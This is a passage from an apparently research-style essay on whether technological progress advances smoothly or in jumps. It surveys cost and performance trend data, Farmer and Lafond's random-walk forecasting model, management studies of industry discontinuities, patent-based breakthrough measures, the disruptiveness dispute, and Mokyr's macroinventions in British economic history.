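The choice of measure matters more for recent decades. An official American index of workstation and personal computer prices fell by about 27% a year from 1993 to 2004, after adjusting for inflation. Nordhaus's measure of the cost of computing fell by about 44% a year from 1990 to 2002. The official index fell more slowly partly because computers also contain screens, drives and software, which don't improve as quickly as processors. A tenfold leap would equal about seven years of progress at the official rate, but about four at Nordhaus's.

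The cost of computing kept falling rapidly after Nordhaus's data end. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, took account of new types of chips and cloud computing, in which users rent computers over the internet. They found that the decline did not slow until the mid-2010s.

### Storing, moving and processing information

Long series that track a whole function, such as storing information, can show what happens when one technology replaces another. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee compared more than a century of data on storing, moving and transforming energy with similar data on information. Performance grew by 19% to 37% a year for information and 3% to 13% for energy. They found no discontinuities, even when a new technology largely displaced an old one, and no clear sign that progress was approaching a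 limit.

A ten-year jump would be much harder to notice in the slowest of these trends. For a technology that improves 3% a year, a ten-year jump arriving one year after the last record would be only a 38% improvement on that record, which could easily be lost among the points on a graph that covers a century. At 37% a year, the same jump would make the technology about 32 times as good.

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed Koh and Magee's data on information technology and found that progress was faster than exponential. The trends curved upwards even on a logarithmic graph, so extending them at their old rate could make later progress look like a jump.

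Telecommunications had no jumps of ten years in data capacity multiplied by distance, although progress sped up considerably. The measure includes distance because signals weaken and blur as they travel, so a high data rate is easier to achieve over a short link. AI Impacts also tested this measure for optical fibre alone from 1975 to 2000, and the total capacity of Atlantic cables from 1956 to 2018. It found no jump of more than ten years in either, although the Atlantic cables changed from copper to glass fibre in the 1980s.

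Before fibre optics, performance doubled every six years, so a technology had to be 3.6 times as good as one from a year earlier to be ten years ahead of the trend. At the later, faster pace, it had to be 45 times as good. These trends also begin after people had started sending messages by electricity, so they leave out the switch from ships to telegraph cables.

### Why a smooth total can have uneven parts

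One explanation for smooth trends is that successive technologies overlap. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and a new one takes over before progress stops. This can keep the record smooth if people can use the new technology by the time it overtakes the old one. Suppose an old device is stuck at 100 units of performance, and a new one starts at 10 and doubles every year. The new device reaches 80 after three years and 160 after four, raising the record by 60%. If people couldn't use it until year six, it would enter at 640 and raise the record by 540%.

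The history of computing partly fits this explanation. In Nordhaus's data, vacuum tubes cover 1942 to 1961, transistors 1956 to 1979, and microprocessors 1971 onwards, so the stages overlap. But costs fell especially fast after 1985, when microprocessors had already taken over. It might be correct to divide the microprocessor era into smaller S-curves, one for each way of making chips, but the explanation becomes hard to test if any steady period can be divided this way.

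Another explanation is that improvements in many components average out. If a product has ten equally expensive parts and the cost of one halves, the product becomes only 5% cheaper. If all ten costs vary independently by 15% a year, the total varies by less than 5%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* applies this reasoning to fields where researchers can make progress on several partly independent problems.

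When parts depend on one another, a jump in one may have no effect on the whole. If a production line has three stages that can handle 100, 100 and 20 items an hour, making the first stage ten times as fast doesn't help, because the third still limits the line to 20. The Google DeepMind paper uses such bottlenecks as a further reason to expect smooth progress. But removing a bottleneck can also cause a jump. Making the third stage ten times as fast raises the line's output from 20 to 100. Range was such a bottleneck for transatlantic flight.

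McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modeled technologies in which improving one component means changing others too. In the model, the number of bottlenecks determined whether progress was steady or came in occasional large changes after long pauses, so a complicated product doesn't necessarily improve smoothly.

The cost data give the averaging explanation mixed support. In Farmer and Lafond's data, American cars and seven chemicals became about 8% cheaper a year. The cost of cars, which have thousands of parts, fell as steadily as that of the steadiest chemical. But the cost of black-and-white televisions fell more erratically than that of several chemicals that improved at a similar rate. Chemical prices may also vary for unrelated reasons, such as the price of oil.

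A third explanation is that companies plan to meet a shared target. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and his forecasts became known as Moore's law. In 1991, between 250 and 300 engineers met in Dallas to start a joint roadmap for the semiconductor industry, and around 3,000 people later took part. A roadmap could make progress smoother because makers of chips, materials and factory equipment would all know what they needed to have ready and when.

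Shared targets can't be the main reason for the overall trend, because computing was already improving quickly in the 1940s, and most of the fastest decade in Nordhaus's table came before the roadmap. Telecommunications had no ten-year jumps over a much longer period, and many other technologies have improved exponentially at their own rates. The roadmap might still have reduced year-to-year variation, which researchers could test by comparing the variation in chip performance before and after 1991.

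*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) offers an explanation that doesn't require a common plan. In its model, inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, which they can then combine again, and the growing supply of ideas produces exponential progress. How quickly a technology improves depends largely on how its parts interact and how its performance changes with size, and only a little on the amount of research effort. Such a process could produce the observed trends, but the model doesn't prove that it did.

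### Databases of many technologies

The performance databases cover more ordinary products than the collections of famous inventions do. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) gathered costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, for *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They included every technology they could find with at least ten years of complete data and a consistent unit, such as a kilogram of a chemical. The series covered 10 to 39 years.

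They compared six formulas by pretending to be at various past dates and forecasting later costs. Their version of Moore's law assumes that cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft, assumes that cost depends on how much people have produced so far:

cost = a × (total production)^(−w)

The constant w measures how strongly production reduces cost. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was close behind. The reason is that total production usually grew exponentially too. If it grows at rate g, then after t years it is proportional to e^(gt), and Wright's law becomes:

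cost = b × e^(−wgt)

This is the same as Moore's law with a yearly rate of w × g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also finds that Wright's law is only slightly more accurate, and that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

The two laws make different predictions when production surges. Suppose that w is 0.5 and that costs normally fall at a logarithmic rate of 10% a year. If total production quadrupled in a year, Wright's law would predict that costs would halve, which would put them about six years ahead of their trend over time. Someone who knew how much factories had produced would not be surprised. The data contain too few surges or collapses in production to show clearly which law is right about cause and effect.

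Christopher Magee's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has compiled a separate database of measures such as performance per dollar and performance per unit of volume. According to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), it covers 28 areas of technology with 71 metrics, and performance in all 28 followed an exponential trend. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) gives growth rates from 3.1% to 65% a year and reports that each area's rate stayed roughly constant.

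An exponential curve can fit a series well even if the series contains a jump. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) reports an R² of 0.79 for piston engines, based on 22 values between 1896 and 1971. This means that the curve accounts for 79% of the variation in performance on a logarithmic scale. If a technology improved at a steady 10% a year for fifty years, except for one jump halfway through equal to ten years of progress, the R² would be 0.98. With a jump equal to a hundred years of progress, it would be 0.84, still higher than for piston engines.

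A close fit over several decades shows that the long-run growth rate is a useful summary, but the fit isn't good evidence against jumps. To look for jumps, researchers have to examine the changes between consecutive observations.

### Technology as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond's model describes those yearly changes. They started with 66 technologies, mostly from the same public database that Nagy and colleagues used, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The model is:

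y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The noise, n(t), is that year's departure from the average, and its standard deviation, K, is the technology's volatility.

This process is called a random walk because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. If an unexpected advance cuts the cost by 20%, the model predicts that the technology will keep that advantage and then improve at its normal rate. A forecast from a fitted trend line would instead have the cost return to the line. The random walk gave better forecasts, especially over short periods. It also suits the study of jumps, since a jump would appear as one very large value of n(t).

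Forecasts become less accurate as they look further ahead, for two reasons. The noise accumulates each year, and any mistake in the estimated drift also repeats each year. If the noise is independent from year to year, and a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes, the typical error after τ years is:

typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the square root comes from the noise and the second from the mistake in the drift. The table gives typical errors as multiples of K, assuming that the forecaster knows K.

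| Years ahead | Drift from 5 yearly changes | Drift from 16 yearly changes | Drift from 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Most of Farmer and Lafond's tests used only five yearly changes, which allowed them to make 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula predicts. Using more past data improved the forecasts, which suggests that growth rates didn't change too often. Farmer and Lafond saw some clear breaks in the trends, but these weren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

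The squared errors were about twice as large as they would be with independent noise. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's noise depend partly on the year before:

n(t) = v(t) + θ × v(t−1)

Here v(t) is a new random shock each year, and θ determines how much of it carries over into the next year. A positive θ means that good years tend to follow good years, so errors build up instead of cancelling out. A θ of 0.63 best matched the size of the errors, and implies a correlation of about 0.45 between one year's noise and the next. But the estimates of θ for individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. Farmer and Lafond thought θ probably differed between technologies, but their series were too short to estimate it reliably for each one.

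They then compared the errors with a Student t distribution, which resembles the bell-shaped normal distribution but has fatter tails, so extreme values are more common. The tails are fat here because five yearly changes give a poor estimate of a technology's volatility. An erratic technology can look stable after five calm years, so an ordinary bad forecast looks extreme.

With θ at 0.63, the errors fit this distribution well. When Farmer and Lafond simulated technologies that followed the model exactly, 16% to 21% of the simulations fit at least as badly as the real data, depending on how they measured the fit. With θ at 0.25, no more than about 1% did. Over the longest periods, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

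### How unusual a ten-year jump would be

With the model, we can measure a jump in standard deviations. The logarithm of the price of solar modules fell by an average of 0.10 a year, with a volatility of 0.15. To get ten years ahead of this trend in one year, solar modules would have to make eleven years of progress. The logarithm would have to fall by 1.10, which means a 67% fall in price. This fall would exceed the expected 0.10 by 1.00, or 6.7 standard deviations.

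The same calculation for other technologies gives very different results. All of the figures use Farmer and Lafond's rounded estimates.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in log cost | Volatility | Fall in one year for a ten-year jump | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 99.6% | 21 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 99.99% | 10 |
| Milk (US) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 20% | 10 |
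| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 67% | 6.7 |
| Methanol | 0.08 | 0.14 | 59% | 5.7 |
| Aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 20% | 2.5 |

Normally distributed noise would produce a ten-year jump in aluminium about once every 160 years, so such a jump wouldn't need a special explanation. A ten-year jump in transistors would be far too large to explain with the model.

How often the model would produce a ten-year jump in solar modules depends almost entirely on the shape of the noise. Such a jump is a surprise of 6.7 standard deviations, which would occur less than once in ten billion years if the noise were normal. With the same volatility but a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has very fat tails, it would occur about once in 1,400 years.

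Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that the yearly noise had fat tails. In their simulations, fat tails mainly increased the errors in short-term forecasts, so fat tails couldn't explain why the real long-term forecasts also had large errors. But this tests what caused most of the error, and rare jumps could exist without contributing much to it.

The data are also too limited to rule out rare jumps. The 53 series contain only about 950 yearly changes. If large jumps happened at a rate of 0.1% a year, the average that AI Impacts found for its trends, we would expect about one in the whole database, with a 39% chance of finding none. Because the forecasts use just five yearly changes, about 1% of the errors should be more than 4.6 times their estimated size even if no technology ever jumps. A few real jumps would be hard to distinguish from these large errors.

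Yearly averages also make jumps look smaller. If a product costs $100 until the end of June and $50 from then on, its average price is $100 in the year before the change, $75 in the year of the change and $50 in the year after. A single fall of 50% looks like a fall of 25% followed by one of 33%. Averaging can also make successive changes look related when they aren't, so it might explain some of the correlation that Farmer and Lafond found.

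The databases over-represent technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. This makes progress look more reliable than it was, though it doesn't necessarily hide sudden improvements. The data also often miss a product's first appearance, because a product usually has to be on sale before anyone records its price. This gap matters more, because many of the large historical jumps happened when a new method first became usable.

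Using a consistent unit of measurement can exclude jumps too. A database might track the price of a kilogram of TNT but would treat nuclear weapons as a separate technology. Even a series on the cost of explosive energy might not have shown the jump of 1945, because nuclear weapons released much more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives but were not clearly cheaper per unit of energy. The databases are therefore better evidence about the usual costs of established products than about the best performance anyone can achieve by any method.

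### The sizes of individual steps

Newer studies of how progress divides into steps use much more data. M'Hamdi and Jeong searched a detailed sample of 29 capabilities of electronic components for bursts, which are runs of one or more years in which the best available products improved by more than about 26% a year. They found 63 bursts, of which 49 (78%) lasted only one year. That share stayed between 72% and 83% when they moderately raised or lowered the threshold.

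When they counted only steps that made a capability more than 2.5 times as good, 18 remained, each lasting a single year. At the original threshold of 26%, there must have been at least 77 steps, since the other 14 bursts lasted two years or more. So up to 23% of the steps of more than 26% were also larger than 2.5-fold. In their larger sample of 204 capabilities, about 11% of yearly observations were steps of more than 26%. If yearly changes followed a single normal distribution with that share of steps, fewer than one in 100,000 of those steps would be larger than 2.5-fold.

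This suggests that large steps in component performance are much more common than a normal distribution would predict. However, progress in each component may not be fat-tailed. If some components improve smoothly and others erratically, their combined data will have fat tails even if each one follows its own normal distribution. The results also depend on when products appeared in two distributors' catalogues.

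These findings are compatible with steady progress in computing as a whole. A computer contains many components, and designers can partly make up for slow progress in one with faster progress in another. Most products also don't use the best available components, so a sudden advance in those components may take years to affect typical performance.

Yin and Wang explain the bursts of records in their data with a model that has two kinds of innovation. Sometimes an innovator replaces every part of a design. At other times, the innovator improves one part of the best existing design and then moves on to the next. Each success creates an opportunity to improve another part, so records tend to come close together. This could help explain why good years follow good years in Farmer and Lafond's data, though Yin and Wang count attempts rather than years.

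M'Hamdi and Jeong found less evidence that a large step leads to further progress. The size of the first year's gain had no clear relationship with the share of the three-year improvement that came in the next two years. They also tried to predict which capabilities would make a large advance in the following year. In 15 of 19 test years, forecasts based on each capability's history alone were more accurate than forecasts that also used 20 indicators of what manufacturers were selling and how they were competing.

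## Studies of technological breaks within industries

Management scholars mostly study technological breaks to learn why established firms fail. They call an advance a discontinuity if it greatly changes the price or performance of an industry's products, or the skills firms need to make them. Ehrnberg (1996), in *Technological Discontinuities and Industrial Dynamics*, defines a discontinuity mainly by the change in skills and says a large change in price and performance often results.

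A break in this sense may equal very few years of earlier progress. If an industry has been improving by 20% a year and a new design doubles what customers get for their money, the design is less than three years ahead of its trend, but firms that can't make it are still in trouble. Jet cars needed very different skills from wheel-driven ones, but the first jet car to take the land speed record was only a little faster. Conversely, the George Washington Bridge was a large jump, yet other builders overtook it within six years.

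### New skills and dominant designs

In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson published a study of cement makers, airlines and manufacturers of minicomputers (computers smaller and cheaper than the mainframes of the time). They followed a key measure of performance in each industry, such as the daily capacity of cement kilns, and looked for sudden large advances. These were rare and separated by long periods of small improvements. In *Identification of technological discontinuities across industries and time periods*, Campo-Rembado and Taylor (2009) object that this kind of research depends on subjective readings of performance data. Grace's judgments about which jumps were robust have the same weakness.

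Tushman and Anderson distinguished breaks that build on an industry's existing skills from breaks that make those skills useless. They expected few new firms to enter an industry after the first kind, because established firms could exploit it best, and many to enter after the second. The data supported both predictions, according to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, although the airlines had no break of the second kind. The distinction helps predict who will profit from a break, but not how far ahead of its trend the new technology will be.

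An industry's break may also come long after the technology becomes available. In *The Emergence and Consequences of Path Dependence in the U.S. Cement Industry*, Uusitalo and Grønhaug describe an energy-saving kiln that went on sale in Europe in 1950 and reached the United States in 1953. American cement makers neglected it for twenty years because fuel was cheap, the kilns were hard to run, and neither they nor their local suppliers knew how to solve the problems. After oil prices rose in 1973, foreign companies entered the American market with the energy-saving process. The advance would therefore appear around 1950 in a record of the world's lowest fuel use, but in the 1970s in a history of American production costs.

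Anderson and Tushman's *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990) describes such breaks as part of a cycle. After a break, many designs compete until most of the industry adopts one, called the dominant design. Firms then make small improvements to it until the next break. Anderson and Tushman expected the competition to last longer when the break had made existing skills useless.

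They tested the cycle on cement, glass and minicomputers. A single standard usually emerged, except where patents played a large part. The original version of a breakthrough never became the standard, which fits Korzekwa's observation that first versions tend to be poor. The standard also lagged behind the best technology available, and sales peaked only after it emerged. So a record may jump well before most customers notice a difference. Murmann and Frenken (2006) reviewed the research on dominant designs and concluded that researchers had to resolve several conceptual and empirical problems before anyone could say whether a dominant design causes the later slowdown in innovation.

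### S-curves and steps

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularised the S-curve in the 1980s as a way for firms to anticipate breaks. His curve plots performance against the effort that people have put into a technology, not against time. A common formula for such a curve is:

performance = limit / (1 + e^(−k × (effort − midpoint)))

Here k sets how steep the curve is. With a limit of 100, a midpoint of 5 and k = 1, the fifth unit of effort raises performance from 27 to 50, but the eighth raises it only from 88 to 95. Foster advised firms to watch for this flattening and move to a technology with a higher limit before their rivals did.

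Clayton Christensen examined this advice in two 1992 papers on the disk-drive industry. He found that the curve flattened at different points for different firms, and that some firms got far more performance than others from the same kinds of components. A plateau at one firm was therefore weak evidence that the technology had reached a physical limit. Progress could also stop because a firm expected the technology to mature and spent less on improving it, which made the expectation come true.

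In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen reports that newcomers to the disk drive industry had an advantage over established firms when a drive's architecture changed, but not when its components did. A new architecture arranges the parts differently, often without improving any of them. The main examples were smaller drives, which at first stored less than larger ones and sold to makers of smaller computers, but later improved enough to take over the larger drives' markets. Because the smaller drives started below the record for capacity, this break might not appear at all in a trend of record capacities, even though it ruined several leading firms.

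Sood and Tellis (2005) found irregular steps and long plateaus more often than clean S-curves. Competing technologies also didn't always replace one another in order. In one of their examples, gas-discharge lamps stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost twenty years, a large improvement put gas discharge back in the lead. A firm that had mistaken the plateau for the top of an S-curve would have abandoned the technology too early.

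The AI Impacts method extends the past trend through a plateau, so the step that ends the plateau must make up for the stalled years before it counts as ahead of the trend. If a lamp had been improving by 5% a year and then stalled for twenty years, it would have to become 4.3 times as good to be ten years ahead.

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) introduced a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which treats progress as a series of sudden improvements separated by waits of varying length. Its forecasts were better than those of established alternatives such as the Gompertz curve, a kind of S-curve.

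These steps are compatible with the smooth trends that Koh and Magee found when they combined successive technologies over a century. For example, four kinds of lamp could each improve only once every four years, by a factor of about 2.07, but in different years, so that one of them improves every year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 207 | 207 | 207 | 207 | 430 |
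| Lamp B | 58 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 249 | 249 | 249 | 249 |
| Lamp C | 69 | 69 | 144 | 144 | 144 | 144 | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| Lamp D | 83 | 83 | 83 | 173 | 173 | 173 | 173 | 358 | 358 |
| Best lamp | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 207 | 249 | 299 | 358 | 430 |

Every lamp has long plateaus and sudden steps, but the best lamp available at any time improves by a steady 20% a year. Lamp A looks equally steady to someone who measures it only in years 0, 4 and 8. Real technologies don't overtake each other at such regular intervals, and the record would still jump if one lamp far outdid the others. But a smooth record over a century is weak evidence about how abruptly any one technology improved, and a firm that makes only lamp A would still see its product improve in sudden steps between long plateaus.

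### Early signs in machine tools

Machine tools cut and shape metal parts. In *Indicators of discontinuous technological change*, Ehrnberg and Jacobsson (1997) asked whether anyone could have predicted two breaks in this industry: the change from conventional to computer-controlled machines, and the change from single computer-controlled machines to flexible manufacturing systems, which link several machines together. For each break, they compared the timing of patents, technical publications, changes in relative prices and the arrival of new firms with when sales took off.

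For computer-controlled machines, the earliest signals were changes in relative prices and the entry of new firms. Patents and publications increased only when the machines were already spreading widely. For flexible manufacturing systems, new firms and publications appeared some years before the large increase in sales. The entry of new firms was therefore the only early signal in both cases.

This is a slim basis for a warning system, because the study covers two breaks that did happen and so can't show how often new firms enter an industry without a break following. It also aimed to predict when a substitute becomes good and cheap enough for a mass market, which may happen years after a jump in performance or without one. Ehrnberg suggests that indicators work best when they track the particular parts of a product that keep it from a mass market. Someone could similarly have anticipated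 the first non-stop Atlantic flight by tracking the range of early aeroplanes.

### Breakthroughs in the text of patents

Case studies of single industries can't cover many inventions, but patents can. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the wording of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. They looked for patents that resembled few earlier ones and many later ones:

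importance = similarity to patents of the next ten years / similarity to patents of the previous five years

The comparison gives more weight to terms that were rare when the older patent appeared. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for a motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". The method therefore counts the phrase's use in a 1990 General Motors patent as a strong link to Tesla's, even though the phrase was common by then.

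To check their method, the researchers collected about 250 patents that various lists describe as historically significant. On average, these scored higher than 74% of all patents, compared with 54% when ranked by citations. Most of that advantage came from comparing patents across different periods, since the patent office recorded citations consistently only after 1947. When the researchers adjusted for each patent's year, the averages were 78% for their method and 75% for citations. The method also badly underrated some of these patents, ranking both pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

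Kelly and his co-authors subtract each year's average score from the scores of that year's patents, then call the top 10% of all patents breakthroughs. The number of breakthroughs per person rose in three waves, from 1870 to 1880, from 1920 to 1935 and from 1985 onwards. Productivity also tended to grow faster after years with more breakthroughs. Because the 10% threshold is chosen, the method can't be used to measure how rare breakthroughs are, only when they were relatively common. Even this depends on how readily people in each field apply for patents. A rush to patent software, for example, can make an early software patent look influential because many similar patents follow it.

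The measure of similarity may also need replacing. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) tested several measures of patent similarity against human judgments and found that recent language models did much better than traditional word-weighting methods, the kind that Kelly and his co-authors adapted.

### The dispute over declining disruptiveness

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive. They used the CD index, which depends on whether later work cites an invention alone or together with the earlier work it cited. For a patent, the index is:

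CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index is (F − B) / (F + B + R), where F is the number of later patents that cite the patent but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If six later patents cite only the patent, two cite both and twelve cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2) / 20, or 0.2. The index ranges from −1 to 1, with 1 for inventions that completely displace what came before. Between 1980 and 2010, the average index for patents fell by 79% to 92%, depending on the field.

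A patent with no recorded references scores 1 if anyone cites it, because B and R are both zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that a fault in plotting software had left 142,362 patents and 972,161 papers with this score out of the study's graphs, though its averages included them. They checked the original documents for 100 patents and 100 papers that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 98 of the patents and 93 of the papers did cite earlier work. Excluding everything that scored 1 almost eliminated the decline for papers and substantially reduced it for patents. On this account, the averages fell largely because record-keeping improved.

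Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline remains when works without references are removed. In their critics' preferred database, the average paper still fell by about 16 percentile points in disruptiveness between 1945 and 2010. They also showed that this database contains a lot of material that isn't research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides. The database used in the original study included 48 of the 100 papers their critics had checked, and it had recorded the references correctly for 45 of those 48. The critics' own statistical model also shows a significant decline for papers and patents.

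The reply makes a good case that the decline in papers isn't only an error in the data. The evidence on patents is weaker because the original patent data begin in 1976. A patent from 1980 may have cited ten earlier ones, only two of which are in the data. The missing references lower B and R and make the patent look more disruptive, and adjusting for patents with no references at all doesn't fix this. *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) corrects for such missing data. According to the University of Basel's *Research has lost none of its innovative drive*, the corrected average for 1980 was 0.09 instead of 0.39, and it fell only to 0.04 by 2005.

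Missing citations distort other comparisons too. *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) finds that American patents look less disruptive than European and East Asian ones partly because data from a single patent office omit much of the citation history of foreign inventions. Some researchers multiply the index by an invention's citation count to reflect its influence, but *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) warns that this exaggerates tiny differences. A patent with an index of 0.02 and 1,000 citations would score 20, while one with an index of 0.9 and ten citations would score 9.

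Even an accurately measured decline in the average wouldn't mean that breakthroughs had become less frequent. If 50 of 1,000 patents are highly disruptive in one year and 100 of 10,000 in a later year, the share falls from 5% to 1% while the number doubles. Macher and his co-authors found that the number of strongly disruptive patents rose over the long term.

Patent text and citations also record how inventors describe and use earlier work, not how well anything performs. A jump that comes mostly from building something larger, like the *Great Eastern*'s, may leave little trace in patents. An invention can also start a busy new field even though its first version performs poorly, as the laser did. Patent measures could still help researchers find jumps by supplying candidates that don't depend on fame. Researchers could draw a random sample of high-scoring patents and a matching sample of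 ordinary ones, then look for jumps in the performance records of both.

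## Great inventions and gradual growth in economic history

Famous inventions have often taken decades to change the economies that produced them. British inventors had built steam engines and cotton-spinning machines well before 1800, but economic growth wasn't in full swing until after 1815, according to Mokyr, in *Long Term Growth and Technological Change*. Slow growth is weak evidence that the machines themselves improved gradually rather than in a jump, because growth in a whole economy depends on how many people use an invention and what else they change to use it.

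### Macroinventions and the improvements that follow them

The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes macroinventions, which are radical new ideas without a clear precedent, from microinventions, which are small steps that improve and adapt existing techniques (*The Lever of Riches*, 1990, cited in Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero, *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, 2021). A macroinvention opens up a new line of improvements, and often isn't worth much without them. Mokyr's *Bottom-up or top-down* describes how hundreds of little-known artisans and engineers in Britain made the famous machines work better and break down less, and how thousands of workers knew how to build, install and repair the machines.

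A macroinvention doesn't always cause a jump, because its first version may perform no better than what people already use, as with the first steamship to cross the Atlantic. Jumps can also come from existing kinds of technology, as with the George Washington Bridge, which was still a suspension bridge.

Mokyr (1990), in *Punctuated Equilibria and Technological Progress*, compared the history of technology with Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould's 1972 theory of evolution. In their theory, most species hardly change for long periods, and new ones appear in comparatively short bursts. Mokyr likened macroinventions to new species and microinventions to the small variations within a species. In a passage from *The Lever of Riches* quoted by Crawford (2023), he argued that genetics accounts for variation within a species better than for the origin of new ones. Similarly, he wrote, economics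 can explain why firms choose one technique over another but has difficulty explaining macroinventions.

*Natural History and Economic History* (Mokyr, 2000) also describes where the comparison fails. Mutations are random, while inventors are usually looking for something they need, even if they sometimes find something else. A new technique can combine ideas from more than two parent techniques. It can also add to the knowledge behind it, as aspirin did when researchers investigated why it relieved pain. The comparison is a useful description, but it gives no estimate of how often macroinventions occur or how far ahead of a trend they are. Gaps in the fossil record, like gaps in old production records, can also make gradual change look sudden.

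Mokyr's work on growth is mainly about why it continued after the Industrial Revolution. The Nobel Prize (2025) background paper notes that earlier discoveries sometimes improved people's lives, but that growth always stopped eventually. Mokyr argues that techniques run into diminishing returns when nobody understands why they work. He thinks this describes China, where a great surge of invention in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries didn't lead to lasting dominance. If he is right, we can't tell from a cluster of macroinventions alone whether the long-run growth rate will change.

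### How slowly industrial Britain grew

In the 1960s, the standard estimates of British growth, by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, showed a sharp acceleration in the late eighteenth century. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised these estimates downwards, most fully in *Output Growth and the British Industrial Revolution* (1992).

| Period | Growth in output, Deane and Cole | Growth in output, Crafts and Harley |
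|---|---|---|
| 1780–1801 | 2.1% a year | 1.4% a year |
| 1801–1831 | 3.1% a year | 1.9% a year |

Britain's population was also growing quickly. On the revised figures, output per person rose by only about 0.5% a year in the early nineteenth century, compared with 1.6% on the old ones. Output per person takes about 140 years to double at 0.5%, and about 44 years at 1.6%.

Much of the revision came from giving less weight to the cotton industry. Suppose a modern sector makes up 5% of an economy and grows by 8% a year, while everything else grows by 1%. The whole economy then grows by 1.35% a year. A historian who mistakenly thought the modern sector made up 20% of the economy would estimate growth at 2.4%.

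The same invented economy shows why gradual growth is compatible with a sudden change in technology. After thirty years at these rates, the modern sector makes up about 28% of output, and the whole economy grows by about 3% a year. Its growth rate has more than doubled, although neither sector has sped up. The sudden change happened thirty years earlier, when the modern sector began to grow at 8% but was too small to affect total output much.

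Some historians also doubt that the rest of the economy was as stagnant as the revised figures suggest. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992) that national totals miss much of what changed, including the work of women and children and the concentration of industry in certain regions. Peter Temin's *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (1997) looked at trade. If only cotton, iron and a few other industries had advanced, Britain should have been importing other manufactured goods, but it was exporting many of them, which suggests that improvement was more widespread.

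These replies suggest that the Industrial Revolution was broader, but they don't revive the claim that national output leapt suddenly. Hewson (2019), in *Discontinuism and Its Discontents*, defends a similar middle position on history in general, arguing that large changes are real but build on what came before and often arrive in steps.

### Testing the distinction with patents

Nuvolari and his co-authors tested the idea of macroinventions on all 13,070 English patents from 1700 to 1850. They scored each patent by how often the engineering and legal literature of the time mentioned it, how many of ten modern reference books included it, and how many of nine biographical sources included its inventor. They treated the patents with the highest scores as macroinventions.

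The macroinventions showed no particular clustering in time, which fits Mokyr's original view that they depend heavily on chance. A few close together wouldn't contradict this, because if macroinventions arrived at random, at an average of one a year, about 8% of years would have three or more. Microinventions did cluster. They tended to follow major breakthroughs and seemed to rise and fall with the economy.

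Robert Allen's rival theory is that high wages made costly experiments with labour-saving machines worthwhile. He also thought that macroinventors were typically outsiders to the trade. Nuvolari and colleagues found that macroinventions did tend to save labour, but that most came from professional engineers. They conclude that the two theories complement each other. The evidence for economic causes is stronger in the United States. Khan and Sokoloff's study of 160 "great inventors", as summarised by Nuvolari and colleagues, found that the inventors' patenting responded to the business cycle and was concentrated in places with cheap transport.

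If macroinventions depend mostly on chance, a steady base rate is about the best a forecaster can do, but if they respond to wages and markets, forecasters might get some warning from prices. The English results can't settle the question, because the scores rely partly on fame. An invention that became important only after decades of small improvements would still score highly, and so might a minor patent by a famous inventor. The results also leave out unpatented inventions.

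Economic historians now generally explain the faster productivity growth from the early 1820s as a delayed result of the macroinventions of the late eighteenth century. If so, even a real burst of radical invention would have taken several decades to show up in national productivity figures.

### General purpose technologies and the electric factory

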